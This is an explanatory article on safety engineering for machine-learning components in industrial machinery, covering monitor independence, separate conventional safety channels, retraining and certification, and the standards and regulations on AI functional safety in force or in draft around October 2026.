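The miss rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If a network misses 1% of faults and an independent monitor also misses 1%, the pair misses one fault in 10,000. If the monitor misses every fault that the network misses, the pair misses one in 100. If the monitor is certain to miss a tenth of the faults that the network misses, and misses 1% of the rest, the pair misses about one in 920, which is still about 11 times the rate for independent safeguards.

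An uncertainty estimate computed from the network's own weights is likely to fail on many of the same inputs as the prediction. If the early layers cannot distinguish a cracked tooth from a healthy gearbox, both the prediction and its uncertainty estimate are unreliable. Dropout masks and ensemble members vary more, but they normally use data from the same sensor and learn from the same labels. If a technician marked early cracks as healthy in the training records, the ensemble members will agree on the wrong label.

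Under TR 5469, a monitor can use AI, but the engineer should consider the monitor's independence from the main system when justifying the design. TR 5469 recommends diversity in the development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, but the members of a standard deep ensemble share all of these.

### A separate safety channel

A stronger design puts the safety function in a conventional channel that the network cannot override. For the gearbox, this could be a second accelerometer wired to a simple circuit that cuts the power above a fixed vibration limit. The network can stop the machine earlier, but the circuit works even if the network is wrong or switched off.

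The safety case can then rest on the trip. If the trip has the same 0.4% failure probability as the earlier switch, and a dangerous fault occurs every ten years, an accident happens about once in 2,500 years. If the network catches four faults in five before they reach the trip, accidents fall to about one in 12,500 years, but the company doesn't need to claim that improvement. It would still have to watch for more faults reaching the trip, which may happen if people trust the network and cancel manual inspections.

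TR 5469 distinguishes these cases by usage level. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that helps to develop one. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, AI is separated from the safety function well enough to have no effect on it. The gearbox network beside a trip is at level C.

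Some hazards are hard to guard against with a simple channel. A vibration limit may react to a cracked tooth only when the tooth is about to break, and a heavy machine takes time to stop, so the trip has to act while the machine can still reach a safe state. The report also notes that tight limits can make an AI controller behave just like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of installing it. A human supervisor does not always solve the problem either. In the report's example, a driver who doesn't know about black ice can't see why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

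Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German institute developed for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. In the simulated task, a robot arm moves a workpiece to a target without hitting a person who enters its workspace. The arm learned its movements by trial and error, which gives no safety guarantee. The institute therefore surrounded the learned controller with protective, monitoring and checking measures, which it calls an AI Safety Envelope. This applies the approach of TR 5469, although the measures are not described as a fully separate conventional channel.

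The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together increased it more than any one alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the controller would have finished safely, and Fraunhofer IKS judged the lost productivity acceptable. The results support layered protection but fall far short of demonstrating an integrity level. Even 10,000 scenarios without a collision would only support the claim that the failure probability is below 0.03% per scenario, and only for people who move as the simulated ones did.

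### Retraining and certification

Certification applies to the version of a network that was assessed, but each round of active learning changes the network. The new version may be better on average but worse on a fault that the old one recognised, so years of good performance by the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

TR 5469 says that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the function moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. In its example classification, AI at usage levels A to C may learn only offline, during development, and only level D allows learning in service.

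BSI's draft of the software part of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, still includes requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software. After a modification, the project must return to the appropriate earlier phase of the safety life cycle. Changing a model's weights counts as a modification even if nobody edits the code.

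The operator can manage this conflict by keeping learning separate from operation. The specialist can label records all year while the machine runs a frozen network. The engineer then trains a candidate, tests it, runs it alongside the old version without letting it act, and submits it for assessment as a new release. The engineer can replay recorded test faults through each candidate at almost no cost, so retraining does not always require damaging another 299 gearboxes. But replay is a valid test only if the sensors are unchanged and the engineer has not used the test faults for training or for choosing between candidates. If a candidate fails on a test fault and the engineer adds that fault to the training set, the next candidate needs a new test fault in its place.

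A plant keeps changing after the network's weights are frozen. Bearings wear, and a replacement sensor may have a different offset, which TR 5469 gives as an example of data drift. If the operator never retrains the network, it may end up certified for conditions that no longer exist.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that keeps learning in service does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified in advance and documented at the initial assessment. This rule suits a fixed retraining procedure better than open-ended active learning, in which nobody knows beforehand which records the algorithm will select or what the network will learn from them.

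### Standards and laws in October 2026

None of the main standards or laws requires Bayesian uncertainty estimates. TR 5469 comes closest to accepting them, because it names Bayesian networks among the possible sources for a run-time monitor. But it is a technical report and sets no requirements, so an engineer cannot be certified against it.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Under TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to fall in class II or III. A posterior over the weights would not by itself move a network from class III to class II, because the class depends on whether engineers can show all the required safety properties.

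The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft scope of the third edition's first part, which BSI put out for comment, includes class I software, but it includes class II only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to the technical report.

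That specification is unfinished too. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The proposed scope of the second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* guidance, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, so it also includes the separate channel.

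In the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted programmable controllers in safety systems because software was harder to inspect than relays, could hide faults for years and was easy to change. Lundteigen describes how industry worked out acceptable methods in the 1990s, which led to IEC 61508. The same objections apply to neural networks and are harder to answer, because there is no complete written specification to check the networks against.

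The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A monitor that updates itself in service fits this description, but it is less clear whether a frozen network does. The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes during its learning phase. It does not specify a method for estimating uncertainty.

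The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, declare accuracy, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider could use a Bayesian model to support its case, but the Act gives such models no special standing.

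In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint considerations on AI, a set of high-level principles that does not prescribe Bayesian methods. The digiLab article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that probabilistic models offer a path to regulatory acceptance because nuclear safety cases already use margins and confidence arguments. That is plausible, but the article does not report that any regulator has accepted such a model.

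### What regulators mean by a credible model

For drug manufacturing, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 defines "credibility" as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The company establishes this trust by collecting evidence. It first defines the question and the model's role, then assesses the risk from how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. A Bayesian interval could be part of that evidence, but the company would still have to show that the interval is reliable in the intended use.

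In *Is Your AI Model Trustworthy And Credible In GMP Processes?* (Pharmaceutical Online, June 2026), Gillian Buckley of PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, gives the example of a model that combines scientific equations with machine learning to monitor a bioreactor. The model detects early signs that a batch is going wrong and suggests a correction, such as a change in the feed. Engineers can compare its predictions with documented results, and the record grows with every batch. Buckley adds that even a small change in how a company uses the model can affect the model's credibility.

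A run of 200 batches tests an early warning only on the batches that go wrong. If four did and the model caught all four, a uniform prior gives a 95% lower credible bound of 55% on its detection rate. Buckley says that models generally become stronger over time because experience encourages greater confidence in them, but experience like this justifies less confidence than she suggests. She also counts reproducible outputs as a reason for trust, but a frozen network that misses a contaminated batch will miss it again on every rerun.
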